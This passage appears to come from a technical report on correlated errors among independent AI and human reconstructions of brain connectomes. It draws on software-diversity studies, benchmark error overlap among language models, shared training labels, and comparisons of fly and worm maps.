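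The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of these programs took the same bad shortcut, using the overall dimensions of a grid when the answer depended on its layout. Builders who share a misconception might likewise make errors at different places in one block of tissue, where a comparison would reveal them, but at the same places in another. Low overlap between two builders' errors on one test is therefore weak evidence that they think differently.

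For the redundancy proposal, joint failures matter more than votes. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) measured how much less often two programs both fail than one program fails. They used three old contest problems, for which people had written thousands of programs before language models were common, and had 14 models write more. The table compares their results for two of the problems with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

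| Pair of programs | Sequence problem, each failing once in 10,000 | Factorial problem, each failing once in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two by people | 168 times better | 212 times better |
| Two by AI | 3,345 times better | 119 times better |
| One of each | 6,342 times better | 407 times better |
| If independent | 10,000 times better | 100,000 times better |

The mixed pairs did best in both cases, though on the factorial problem they achieved less than one per cent of the benefit expected if the programs failed independently. In some groups of programs for the sequence problem, mixed pairs did better than they would have with independent failures. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming such negative covariance for a real system.

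The sequence problem gives the program two numbers. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, about 43 per cent of the human programs failed, compared with about 2.5 per cent of those from commercial AI models. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 inputs, so many people probably assumed that the numbers would arrive in ascending order. On the third problem, people did much better than AI. The AI programs failed at high rates on nearly every input, probably because they did not follow the required output format.

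These results are also relevant to the dispute between Hatton and Sha. For human-written programs on the sequence problem, adding a second version improved reliability 168-fold when each program failed once in 10,000 inputs, and about 1,900-fold when each failed once in 10 million. The benefit kept growing as the programs improved, as Hatton's argument requires, but it fell further short of what independent failures would give. Almeida and colleagues warn that a single remaining fault can dominate the figures for the most reliable programs.

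### Errors that AI models share when they answer questions

Most measurements of error correlation between AI models come from questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers more than 350 models. On one large collection of multiple-choice results, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 13 per cent expected if they had picked at random. On another collection the figure was 60 per cent. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer in 97 per cent of the cases where both were wrong.

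Errors in numerical answers can be correlated too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while the figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The three models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, so a forecaster who consulted all three learned little more than by consulting one.

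It is unclear whether better models will share fewer errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger coding models failed in more distinctive ways. The kind of task may explain the difference. Weak models guess on multiple-choice questions, which scatters their errors, but when they write programs, many choose the same slow method, and their programs time out on the same inputs. Brain reconstruction involves both choices between a few options and open-ended inference, so neither trend necessarily holds for builders.

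Even when models share many errors, a minority may have the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote of 15 models scored 84 per cent, below the best single model's 91 per cent. Yet for 98 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. An investigator could do far better than the vote, but only if they could recognise the right answer.

A danger remains that every model will get the same question wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2 per cent). Chen's prediction of this rate, based on how often each pair of models failed together, was only 2.1 to 2.3 per cent. There was no gap between the predicted and actual rates with two models, but one grew as Chen added more.

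Counting how often each pair of builders errs together may not show whether comparing all their work would reveal every error. Suppose three builders, A, B and C, work on the same four places. In one case, A and B are wrong at the first place, A and C at the second, B and C at the third, and nobody at the fourth. In another case, all three are wrong at the first place, and each is wrong alone at one of the others. The pairwise counts are the same in both cases, because each builder errs at two places and each pair errs together at exactly one. But if every builder who errs at a place gives the same wrong answer, comparing all three reveals every error in the first case and misses the error they all share in the second.

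Chen's counts are small, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a question every model gets wrong. The effect also depended on the format. Of 79 science questions, 10 were missed by every model in free-response form, but none were in multiple-choice form. When there are only a few options, some weak model will usually guess right. When every model misses a free-response question, their wrong answers may still differ, and a comparison would catch those errors.

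### What carries over to brain reconstruction

Nearly all the experiments above had an oracle, a trusted way to tell whether an output was correct. Knight and Leveson could count shared failures because they compared each program with a gold program, and comparing the 18 coding-agent programs only with each other would have revealed no faults. For a scan, the closest thing to an oracle is the small part of the tissue that experts have labelled. Elsewhere, checkers would see only where the reconstructions disagree, as Hatton and Roberts did with the programs they compared.

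The programmers also had a written specification with one correct behaviour for each input. Nogueira and colleagues call this a best case and argue that if failures overlap there, they are unlikely to become independent in messier work. This worry is reasonable for emulation, where nobody has settled which biological details to copy. But vague instructions could also make failures overlap less, because builders that interpret them differently will visibly disagree. The most dangerous errors would occur where every builder misreads a vague instruction in the same way.

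The programs in these experiments received exact inputs, while builders would work from images with missing and damaged sections, which adds a cause of shared failure. However, the tissue can expose some mistakes. For example, a builder that wrongly joins two neurons may produce a cell with two cell bodies, whereas a programmer who forgot the 180-degree case had no such clue in the input.

The exact numbers from these experiments can't be assumed to apply to brain emulations. In Almeida and colleagues' study, the benefit of a second AI-written program ranged from about a third of the benefit expected if failures were independent on one problem to about a thousandth on another. It does seem likely that keeping workers apart will not make their failures independent, since it didn't for students in the 1980s or for AI models in 2026. Using models from different developers appears to help more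 than giving one model different instructions, so several copies of one AI builder with different settings would probably add little.

If developers do test builders on labelled tissue, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a suitable measure for pairs. Among questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, it counts how often both give the same wrong answer, which is the rate at which comparing them would miss an error. With three or more builders, Chen's result means developers would also need to count joint errors across the whole group.

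Such an experiment could show that a set of builders is unsafe to rely on, but not that their failures are independent at the very low error rates people might want. Butler and Finelli reached that conclusion for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and the error rates needed to emulate a brain with billions of neurons would be at least as hard to measure.

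## Shared training data and shared assumptions in automated brain reconstruction

The programmers and coding agents in those experiments shared a specification but had no worked answers to copy. Brain builders are trained on worked answers, in the form of labelled volumes, and developers of different builders sometimes use the same volumes.

### From a label to an error in the map

One common type of segmentation network estimates where the boundaries between cells are in a small block of the scan. During training, a program compares these estimates with the experts' labels and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The network then runs on the rest of the scan, and other software groups the voxels between boundaries into cells. A flood-filling network instead starts from a point inside one cell and repeatedly predicts which nearby voxels belong to it. Both methods treat the labels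 as correct during training. If a labeller joined two axons by mistake, training would count it as an error when a network correctly kept them apart.

Labellers sometimes have to choose where to draw a boundary because the images don't show it clearly, as when a membrane passes through a section at a slant and appears as a blur. In *FlyWire*, Dorkenwald, McKellar and colleagues (2021) published the labels made for the FlyWire map of a female fly's brain. Some cover places where an early version of the software failed. There, labellers often deliberately cut structures inside cells into extra pieces, accepting some split errors to prevent merge errors. This is sensible for one map because merge errors usually take more work to repair, but two builders trained on these labels would tend to make the same splits.

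Omissions from training data can do similar damage. Lindsey, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Reconstruction of a Serial-Section EM Drosophila Brain with Flood-Filling Networks*, found segmentation errors in areas such as glia (the brain's supporting cells), whose textures were rare in the training labels. Because they had noticed the problem, they were able to train a second network to recognise six kinds of region and block segmentation in some of them, which prevented some of the errors.

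### The public training volumes

The best-known labels for the fly come from CREMI, a 2016 contest. It provided three training cubes of adult fly brain, each 5 micrometres on a side and consisting of 125 images of 1,250 by 1,250 pixels, and three similar cubes for testing. Together, the training cubes contain about 586 million voxels. They come from a scan called FAFB, which contains 39.4 trillion voxels of tissue, so they cover about one part in 67,000 of it.

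CREMI lists the people who made its labels. Peter Li and Jan Funke supplied initial segmentations, which the company Ariadne and Chris Ordish corrected. Funke and Stephan Saalfeld then reviewed part of the result. Julia Buhmann and Chong Zhang marked the synaptic clefts (the narrow gaps between sending and receiving cells), and Funke reviewed their work. Funke marked which cells were partners, and Buhmann reviewed those labels. A misunderstanding shared by two or three people could therefore have affected the labels for every synapse. The organisers warned users that "training data is never perfect" and promised corrected versions.

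SNEMI3D, a 2013 contest, did the same for mouse cortex. The images came from Jeff Lichtman's laboratory at Harvard, and one neuroanatomist, Daniel Berger, labelled them by hand.

Contests also spread methods. The review *How innovations in methodology offer new prospects for volume electron microscopy* credits many advances in segmentation to these two contests and an earlier one. It describes most leading methods for finding cell boundaries as variants of one network design, the U-Net, and flood-filling networks as the main alternative. Developers who have never used each other's labels may still have chosen the same design because it scored well on the same cubes.

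### Which maps learned from which labels

Eckstein and colleagues (2024) note in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster* that the FAFB scan has two automatic segmentations. Different groups made them, but they are not fully independent because their training data overlap. Lindsey and colleagues trained Google's version on all three CREMI cubes, and the FlyWire labels include the same three cubes, realigned. Each group also added its own training data. Google's team corrected 201 million voxels of an earlier segmentation, and the FlyWire team relabelled one CREMI cube and added volumes of structures that were rare in CREMI.

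FlyWire's synapses come from a detector with narrower training data. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, the 2024 paper on the finished map, reports that Buhmann and colleagues trained and validated the detector only on CREMI. CREMI's three cubes all come from the calyx, a small region of the fly brain, and contain 1,965 synapses. The detector found about 244 million synapses across the brain, or about 124,000 for each labelled one, and its accuracy varies by region. The FlyWire team used a second network's map of synaptic clefts to score the detections. This check is useful, but if the second network learned from the same cubes, it may fail on the same unfamiliar synapses.

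| Map or segmentation | What the software is known to have learned from |
|---|---|
| Google's segmentation of FAFB | All three CREMI cubes, plus corrected output of an earlier segmentation |
| FlyWire neurons (also FAFB) | All three CREMI cubes, one also relabelled, plus added volumes |
| FlyWire synapses | CREMI only |
| Hemibrain (part of another female fly's brain) | Labels unclear; the method was flood-filling networks |
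| Male fly nervous system | Labels unclear; the method was flood-filling networks |
| Test block of mouse visual cortex, 2017 | 530 million voxels that experts labelled in the same tissue |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex (MICrONS) | Labels unclear |

SNEMI3D may have influenced these maps mainly through the methods it helped to popularise, since it is not a known source for any of them. The hemibrain and the male fly were imaged with a different kind of microscope than FAFB, and their clearest connection to Google's FAFB segmentation is the flood-filling method.

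Some agreement between maps comes from how analysts filter them. Virtual Fly Brain's *EM Imaging and Reconstruction* (2026) explains that analysts commonly discard connections of only one or two detected synapses because these are the least reliable. Two maps filtered this way will both lack a weak connection even if the fly had it.

### Checkers that learn from earlier checking

Proofreading produces many new labels quickly, so developers use them to train checking software. In *An Error Detection and Correction Framework for Connectomics*, Zung, Tartavull and colleagues (2017) needed about 560 hours of expert work to label 530 million voxels from scratch. They trained a boundary network on these labels, ran it on a block of mouse cortex containing 4,800 million voxels, and had people correct the output in about 670 hours. They covered more than seven times as much tissue per hour this way.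 They then used the corrected block to train software that detects and fixes errors. Any mistake by the boundary network that the proofreaders missed was therefore labeled as correct in that software's training data.

In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to the male fly. They trained a network on 40,000 earlier decisions by human proofreaders about whether to join two fragments. The network's input is a cube of the scan about one micrometre wide, with the two fragments marked. On 20,000 other decisions, it reached over 90 per cent precision (the share of its proposed joins that were right) at 90 per cent recall (the share of right joins that it proposed). A fifth of the candidates were real joins, so proofreaders who examined only the proposed joins would find 90 per cent of the real ones with about 20 per cent of the work.

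The team then ran Autoproof on about a million loose fragments that nobody had examined, and automatically added 200,000 of its proposed joins to the map. They estimate that this saved about four years of one person's work. To choose a cut-off, they had one proofreader check 2,000 random proposals and a second check those that the first had not found clearly correct. By the first proofreader's judgement, the expected error rate was below 3 per cent, though the two did not always agree. A rate of 3 per cent would mean 6,000 fragments attached to the wrong neuron. That may be acceptable, because the map would otherwise have lacked most of the fragments, but anyone who trains a later builder on this map should know which joins people made and which Autoproof made.

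There is also a selection effect, because people mostly judged pairs to which the flood-filling network had given an intermediate score. Pairs that the network scored confidently but wrongly would rarely have reached a proofreader, so Autoproof was trained on few examples of the errors for which a second opinion would be most valuable.

### One model trained on four connectomes

*ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) tested general AI models on proofreading decisions from FlyWire and MICrONS. The models saw pictures of the cells' shapes but not the scan. On yes-or-no questions about split errors, the best model scored 75 per cent for the fly and 79 per cent for the mouse, compared with 84 and 90 per cent for trained students. On merge errors it scored 63 and 62 per cent, compared with the students' 74 and 80. The researchers used proofread neurons as the examples without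 a merge error, assuming that proofreaders had removed every merge, so a model that correctly spotted a missed merge would have been marked wrong.

In the much larger follow-up, *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) pooled 716,485 decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly connectomes and trained a single model on both cell shapes and electron microscope images. They report human-level accuracy at correcting split errors and identifying merge errors. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version using only the images scored 94.2 per cent on splits and 91.1 per cent on merges.

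The model is also well calibrated on data like its training data. For example, about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence match the experts' decisions. Accuracy and calibration both get worse on unfamiliar data, though Brown, Farkas and colleagues found that they could predict where this would happen from how much the new data differed from the training data. Li and colleagues saw a similar loss when they trained smaller networks on mouse and fly data alone. One network scored 86 per cent on merge errors in mouse data and 80 per cent in fly data, but 67 per cent in human data.

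The first release of *ConnectomeBench2* had 401,170 samples. Software generated about 44 per cent of them as controls, such as two neighbouring fragments that proofreaders had not joined, so not every "decision" in the collection records a person examining a location and making a choice. Developers randomly assigned cubes of tissue 50 micrometres wide to training, validation or testing. This keeps a model from being tested on tissue it has already seen, but the test cubes still come from the same brains, segmentations and proofreading projects as the training cubes.

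Suppose a segmentation contains 1,000 false merges of some subtle kind, and proofreaders recognise only 700 of them. A checker that imitated the proofreaders perfectly would flag those 700 and approve the other 300. It would score 100 per cent on held-out decisions and appear perfectly calibrated, because both tests treat the proofreaders' judgement as correct. If a new builder then learned from the proofread map, it would tend to make merges like the remaining 300, and the checker would tend to approve them. Training both systems on more decisions from the same proofreaders would reinforce the error.

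Ko, Jeong and Wang (2026) acknowledge this limit in *ContactCut*. Their software divides a falsely merged object in two, and its score measures agreement with recorded corrections, not verified neuron identity. They also tested the ConnectomeBench2 method on the same task. On mouse data, where 1 is a perfect match with the recorded correction, ContactCut scored 0.66 and the ConnectomeBench2 method scored 0.39, barely above the 0.36 for leaving the object whole. The ConnectomeBench2 method often gave no usable answer, which counted as zero, and on fly data the researchers had to substitute for some missing inputs. Even so, a model that identifies merge errors as well as people do may be much worse at repairing them.

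### Twenty groups and the same false bundles

Builders can also make the same errors because they rely on the same assumption, even if they share no training data. The clearest example comes from MRI, which shows bundles of many thousands of fibres rather than single neurons. Diffusion MRI measures the directions in which water moves through brain tissue. Tractography software follows these directions from one voxel to the next to infer where the bundles run.

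Maier-Hein, Neher and colleagues (2017), in *The challenge of mapping the human connectome based on diffusion tractography*, simulated a scan of a brain with 25 known fibre bundles, and 20 research groups submitted 96 reconstructions of it. On average, a reconstruction contained 21 of the true bundles and 88 false ones. Forty-one false bundles appeared in most reconstructions, some of them in 81 to 95 per cent. A majority vote would have accepted all 41, and even if it had also accepted every true bundle, 62 per cent of the accepted bundles would have been false.

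When the organisers gave two tractography programs the exact, noise-free fibre directions, the results still contained 102 false bundles on average, so poor images were not the main cause of these errors. The directions themselves are ambiguous. Suppose one bundle runs from A to B and another from C to D, and the two run side by side through a narrow passage. The directions inside the passage fit routes from A to D and from C to B as well as they fit the real ones.

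*Prevalence of white matter pathways coming into a single white matter voxel* estimates that 50 to 70 per cent of the fibre directions in the brain's voxels carry more than one known bundle. *Mesoscale Brain Mapping* describes the IronTract challenge, in which teams traced fibres in scans of macaque brains and compared the results with the paths of injected tracers. Software has become better at handling fibres that cross, but many teams' methods still failed where fibres branched, fanned out or turned. The tracers could expose these shared failures because the tracer paths did not depend on the scans' measurements of water movement.

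Electron microscopy is far less ambiguous because it shows the membranes of individual cells. Missing sections could still lead builders to make the same errors if they all assume that axons run straight across the gap.

### Measuring how often two networks fail together

No published study appears to have directly measured the error correlation between two segmentation networks. Developers publish each network's accuracy, but that is weak evidence of how much two networks' errors overlap. For example, Li and colleagues adapted three general AI models to the full ConnectomeBench2 collection, and all scored within about a point of ConnectomeBench2's own image-only model. The four models could have similar scores whether they missed the same hard cases or largely different ones.

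The measurement needs one scan, two segmentations and a set of correct answers that neither builder has used. Those answers could be hand-drawn skeletons, which are lines traced along the middle of neurons. Lindsey and colleagues divided such skeletons into short steps and marked each step as correct, split, merged or missing. An investigator would mark each step for both segmentations and count the steps where both are wrong.

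For example, suppose network A is wrong at 2,000 of 100,000 steps and network B at 3,000. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong at about 60 steps. If both are actually wrong at 900, B is wrong at 45 per cent of the steps where A is wrong. The investigator would then check how often the two networks made the same error, such as joining the same two neurons. If they did so at 600 of the 900 steps, comparing the two maps would reveal 3,500 mismatches but miss those 600 shared errors. A single mistake often causes errors at several neighbouring steps, so the margin of error should be calculated by resampling whole neurons instead of single steps.

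The two FAFB segmentations would be a good place to start. The finished FlyWire map would be a poor answer key, because people made it by correcting the FlyWire segmentation. Where they overlooked an error, FlyWire would be scored as correct and Google's segmentation would be scored as wrong if it didn't contain the same error. Hand-traced skeletons avoid this problem, and Lindsey and colleagues had them for more than 500 neurons. But these neurons belong to the fly's olfactory system and are concentrated around the region where CREMI's cubes come from, so both networks may do unusually well on them.

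A single measurement of overlap would not show why networks share errors. To find the cause, developers could train four networks, using each of two designs on each of two sets of labels. If networks with the same labels but different designs share more errors than networks with the same design but different labels, the labels matter more. Developers should count errors next to damaged or missing sections separately, because the scan itself could make every network fail there.

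Google's segmentation already makes some use of differences between networks. The team combined five segmentations from three saved versions of its network, and kept voxels together only where all five did. This removed merge errors that appeared in only some of the segmentations. But all three versions had been trained on the same labels, so a merge error that those labels made more likely could have remained in all five segmentations.

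### Making builders differ

Using separate labellers is the most direct remedy for mistakes in the labels. One CREMI cube has a second set of labels, which makes it easy to test how much this would help. Developers could train the same network once on each set and see how many errors disappear or move. For an important brain, two teams could label the same blocks without seeing each other's work or starting from the same software's output. They could then reconcile their labels to make a test set, while each builder trained on only one team's labels.

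Training builders on different tissue guards against omissions. Janelia's *FlyEM Connectome Project EM Neural Circuits Source Data* includes labelled blocks from the fly's optic lobe, which processes vision. For mammals, SegEM offers labelled cortex, and AxonEM offers one volume of mouse tissue and one of human tissue, each 30 micrometres on a side and 216 times the volume of a CREMI cube. However, networks often do worse on tissue unlike their training data. If one builder is trained only on very different tissue, it may be so much less accurate that it contributes mostly false alarms. Giving each builder labels from different parts of the same brain would probably be better.

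Architectures can differ in what information they use as well as in how they process it. ContactCut chooses where to cut using only the sizes of the two resulting pieces and the contact between them, not the scan itself. It worked almost as well on the fly when its developers trained it on the mouse. *Probe-EM* (2026) searches for split errors without being trained on past proofreading, and reduced manual proofreading time by a third in one test. Neither would necessarily miss the same errors that proofreaders miss. Li and colleagues found that the best of the general AI models they had adapted lost less accuracy on unfamiliar species than purpose-built networks did, at least on merge errors. But language models tend to give the same wrong answers, which is a reason not to use several of them as the only checkers.

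Developers can also vary the loss function, the penalty that training tries to reduce. If it counts wrong voxels, a bridge a few voxels wide between two axons adds almost nothing to the penalty, even though it joins two neurons. A loss function based on whether the right parts stay connected would penalize that bridge heavily. Developers could also tune one builder to avoid merges and another to avoid splits. The two would disagree at many doubtful places, so investigators would have more work, but fewer errors would go unexamined.

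Two builders that started from the same trained network could keep some of its errors, even if their developers later hired different labellers. *Catena* (2026), a software suite for connectomics, supplies trained networks along with their training data so that laboratories can adapt the networks to their own scans, which saves small teams a great deal of work. Developers would need to disclose their starting networks as well as their labels before anyone could treat two builders as separate.

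## Comparisons between independently made maps of fly and worm brains

Two maps of fly brains can disagree because someone made a mistake or because the flies had different brains. Making both maps from one scan, as in the redundancy proposal, rules out the second explanation, but most published comparisons are between different animals.

### One scan, reconstructed more than once

The best test case is FAFB, the fly scan that Google and the FlyWire team segmented separately.

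Google's team checked its segmentation against hand tracings of 525 neurons. The software had not merged 491 of them with any other neuron in the set. However, the test could only detect merges between two traced neurons, so it could have missed merges with the rest of the brain's roughly 139,000 neurons. The software also left the neurons in many pieces, with one split across 23 segments and another across 31, counting only segments that covered more than 3 micrometres of the neuron.

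Some of the disagreements came from errors by the human tracers, and the team deleted 156 misplaced points from the hand tracings. The comparison also reported a false merge between two neurons that really were fused for about 25 micrometres, either in the living fly or because of damage during preparation. Even with hand tracing as the standard, someone had to check the images to see which side was right.

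Agreement on synapses was lower. People linked segments from an earlier version of Google's segmentation to find the inputs to 38 hand-traced neurons. On average, they recovered about 64 per cent of the synapses that a full manual search had found for each input partner, though in a few cases they found synapses the manual search had missed.

There is still no direct comparison of Google's segmentation with FlyWire's, but there is a partial comparison of two synapse detectors. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* reports that FlyWire's team kept about 130 million of its 244 million detected synapses after removing duplicates, detections outside any segment, and those that a second network scored too low. The second network therefore rejected at most about 114 million of the first network's detections. Requiring two detectors to agree removes false synapses but can't restore real ones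 that the first missed.

White and colleagues published the first wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, from electron micrographs of several worms, and later groups went back to the same micrographs. *Structural properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network* (Varshney, Chen and colleagues, 2011) added or changed more than 3,000 synaptic contacts in a diagram that ended up with fewer than 9,000. Some of these filled gaps in the original coverage, so the figure is not an error rate. *Whole-animal connectomes of both Caenorhabditis elegans sexes* (Cook, Jarrell and colleagues, 2019) rescored the old micrographs with the help of software. Both groups knew the earlier diagram, so their agreement with it is weaker evidence that it is correct. Their changes are more informative, because they show that experts were still revising the worm's list of synapses decades after the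 first reading, even though it has only 302 neurons.

### Proofreading the same neurons twice

An easier test is to proofread some neurons again. FlyWire's team picked 826 random neurons from the central brain and mixed them with about 3,100 segments that it had reason to re-examine. The reviewers did not know which were which. The team then compared the random neurons before and after the review and got an average F1 score of 99.2 per cent by volume. F1 combines the share of the old neuron that reviewers kept with the share of the new neuron that was already there. For example, if reviewers cut 5 units of volume from a 1,000-unit neuron and added 11, the score would be 99.2 per cent.

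The score measures how much a second expert changes the first expert's work. It is weaker evidence that the work is right, because both experts belonged to the same project and looked at the same images, and the second started from the first's answer.

Measuring by volume also hides missing connections, because a neuron's thick branches contain most of its volume but its thin twigs carry most of the sites where it receives signals. FlyWire's proofread neurons include 93.7 per cent of the detected sending sites but only 44.7 per cent of the receiving sites. Multiplying the two suggests that the map has both ends of about 42 per cent of detected synapses. A neuron could therefore score 99 per cent by volume and still lack more than half of its inputs. Raising the share of receiving sites to 50 per cent would require proofreading more than 700,000 further fragments.

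The map also contains false synapses, so the FlyWire team's analyses treat two neurons as connected only if the map shows at least five synapses between them. This keeps 2.7 million of about 15.1 million connections. The team calls the cut-off reasonable but arbitrary. It expects the remaining connections to be accurate, assuming that errors are statistically independent.

Suppose 28 per cent of detected synapses are false. If the errors are independent, the chance that five detections are all false is 0.28⁵, or about 1 in 580. But if a merge error attaches a branch with five synapses to the wrong neuron, all five are wrong together, and the threshold does not filter out the false connection. Such errors happen. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) report in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* that segmentation errors regularly attached the wrong cell body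 to a neuron, and that some of these swaps lasted until late in proofreading. Missed synapses can also cluster, because some neurons look almost black inside and the software detects synapses poorly all along their axons.

### Maps of two different flies

The hemibrain, which covers about half of a second female fly's central brain, differs from FlyWire in its synapse detector as well as its microscope and segmentation method.

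| | FlyWire | Hemibrain | Male fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | Thin slices, 4 × 4 × 40 nanometres per voxel | Ion beam shaves the block, 8 × 8 × 8 | Ion beam shaves the block, 8 × 8 × 8 |
| Segmentation | Boundary-detecting network | Flood-filling network | Flood-filling network |
| Proofreading | 33 person-years | 50 person-years | 44 person-years |

The mapping projects have more people in common than machines. Some of the researchers who sorted FlyWire's neurons into types had done the same for the hemibrain. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes a newer map of a fly's brain and nerve cord that relied partly on proofreaders at Princeton and the company SixEleven, who had also worked on FlyWire.

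To compare the first two maps, Schlegel and colleagues warped the hemibrain's neurons into FlyWire's coordinates and used a program to score how similar each pair of neurons was in shape. They checked the best matches for 237 neurons by eye and estimated from these that 99 per cent of hemibrain neurons have a counterpart in FlyWire with a closely matching overall shape.

The maps agreed much less on how to group the neurons. The hemibrain's makers had proposed 5,235 cell types based on shape. Schlegel and colleagues found 56 per cent of these without ambiguity and another 13 per cent after merging or splitting types, but they could not re-identify the remaining 32 per cent. Some of those neurons were cut off at the edge of the hemibrain. More often, similar types had no clear boundaries between them, and the divisions drawn in one fly did not fit the other. The hemibrain's makers had traced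 real neurons but had mistaken quirks of one half of one brain for features of the species. Two builders working only from the hemibrain scan might have drawn the same divisions.

Schlegel and colleagues counted two cell types as connected if the map showed even one synapse between them. They found 53 per cent of the hemibrain's connections again in FlyWire. (They also write that over half of the wiring graph is unique to one brain, which seems to rest on a stricter count.) The two sides of FlyWire's own fly did not match much better, with about 60 per cent of the connections on one side also appearing on the other.

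Stronger connections were far more likely to appear in all three hemispheres, one from the hemibrain and two from FlyWire. A connection with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 16 per cent chance of appearing on both sides of FlyWire. Connections with more than ten synapses in any one hemisphere appeared in the others over 90 per cent of the time. These strong connections make up 16 per cent of the total but contain about 79 per cent of the synapses.

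Even when a connection recurs, its strength can vary widely. Connections with 30 synapses in the hemibrain average 29 in FlyWire, but a quarter of them have fewer than 13 there, and one in twenty has only one or two. An emulation built from averages over many flies would be badly wrong about the strength of many individual connections, though it would get the typical one right.

A checker can't tell from counts alone whether two maps differ because of biology or error. The mushroom body, where flies store memories of smells, appears to have differences of both kinds. FlyWire has about 2,590 Kenyon cells (the region's main neurons) on each side, while the hemibrain has 1,917. Schlegel and colleagues think this difference is real and may come from the larva's diet. But in parts of the same region, the hemibrain shows more than twice as many receiving sites as FlyWire, which they attribute to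 the synapse detectors.

Researchers still use agreement across flies as evidence of accuracy. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* judges FlyWire's accuracy partly by comparing it with earlier maps made by other methods, and does not try to separate biological from technical variation. This is sensible when two maps agree, since maps of different flies are unlikely to share an accidental error, but disagreements are much harder to interpret.

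### How much variation could be noise

Schlegel and colleagues built a simple model of the map-making process to find out how much of the difference between the two sides of FlyWire could be technical.

1. They took the connections on the left side and scaled each one up to make an imaginary complete brain. In one part of the mushroom body, for instance, the map has only 52.5 per cent of the receiving sites, so they multiplied those connections by 1.9.
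2. They imitated proofreading by drawing synapses at random from this imaginary brain until they had as many as the real map contains. They then added false synapses and removed real ones at the detector's known error rates. (About 28 per cent of its detections are false, and it misses about 23 per cent of real synapses.)
3. They did this twice in each round, once with the left side's level of completeness and once with the right side's. Both results came from the same imaginary brain, so any difference between them was noise.
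4. After 500 rounds, they had a range of differences that noise alone would produce for connections of each strength, and they compared the real left–right differences with it.

If the map shows 21 synapses for a connection in that part of the mushroom body, the imaginary brain would have 40. Drawing about half of them at random gives 21 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so two draws would often differ by four or five synapses even if the detector made no mistakes. One real connection has 30 synapses on the left and 23 on the right, a difference that noise alone could produce in the model.

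On average, 65 per cent of the observed differences fell inside the range expected from noise, and for the weakest connections the share was close to 100 per cent. Schlegel and colleagues suggest treating differences in strength of 30 per cent or less as possible noise. Their range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so if noise were the only cause, about 90 per cent of differences should fall inside it. The shortfall suggests that some of the variation is biological. Small biological differences can also fall inside the range, so the 65 per cent figure is not the share of variation caused by noise.

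The model treats each synapse as independent, as does the five-synapse threshold. But proofreaders attach or miss whole twigs, so the synapses on a twig are captured or missed together. If the 40 synapses sat on ten twigs of four, the standard deviation would be about 6 instead of 3. Noise could then explain more of the differences, which would weaken the evidence for biological variation.

Comparing the left and right sides also can't reveal an error that affects both equally. Both sides of FlyWire came from one scan, one segmentation and one synapse detector. If the detector misses half of the synapses of some cell type on both sides, the two sides still match. The 30 per cent rule is therefore a guide to random error but doesn't limit how large a shared error could be.

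### Sex differences or technical differences

The complete male fly map made this problem more pressing, because any technical difference from the female maps could look like a difference between the sexes. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the male-fly paper, explains how the team tried to tell the two kinds of difference apart.

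The researchers compared cell types instead of single neurons. They ignored connections with fewer than 8 synapses in the male or 11 in the female (FlyWire), which reduced 3.74 million connections to 721,000. They then scaled the male's synapse counts down to match the female's. For each remaining connection, they divided the difference between the sexes by the typical difference between the left and right sides of one brain. A large result meant the two flies differed by much more than the two halves of either fly's brain. They also corrected statistically for the many tests.

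Their method still flagged about 72,000 connections between types that look the same in both sexes, well over half of the total. The researchers reviewed the 500 such types that came up most often and changed the classification of fewer than five. Most of the apparent differences came from segmentation problems or inconsistent definitions of cell types, so they excluded the whole group. That may have removed some real sex differences, and they describe their final figure as a lower bound.

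These false alarms are direct evidence of common-mode failure in brain maps, which so far we have had to infer mostly from software. The statistical test used the variation between the left and right sides of a brain as its measure of noise. This works if technical errors affect the two sides independently, but Berg and colleagues found that technical noise is more often correlated across both sides of one brain. A shared error shifts both sides away from the other fly while leaving them in close agreement, so it shows up in the test as a statistically significant difference between the flies.

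In the antennal lobe, the fly's first centre for smell, neurons that carry signals from the antennae seemed to provide more input to the next stage in the male than in FlyWire's female. The hemibrain, a third map, also came from a female but resembled the male, so sex was not the explanation. Berg and colleagues concluded that FlyWire was the outlier, very likely because of its imaging and segmentation. However, the hemibrain and the male map share imaging and segmentation methods, so they could also share a bias, and their agreement does not prove that FlyWire is wrong.

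Mapping both sides of the male's brain also helped. One type of visual neuron has a single cell on each side of the female FlyWire brain, but an earlier study of the male's right optic lobe had not found it. The type could have been mistaken for a female-specific one until the researchers found it in the male's left optic lobe. They now think the cell failed to develop on the right.

Such conclusions keep changing as the analysis improves. The final version by Berg and colleagues, published in *Cell* in September 2026, lists 289 male-specific cell types, up from 262 in the preprint, and 138 cell types whose form differs between the sexes, up from 114.

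### What other brains can reveal about one brain

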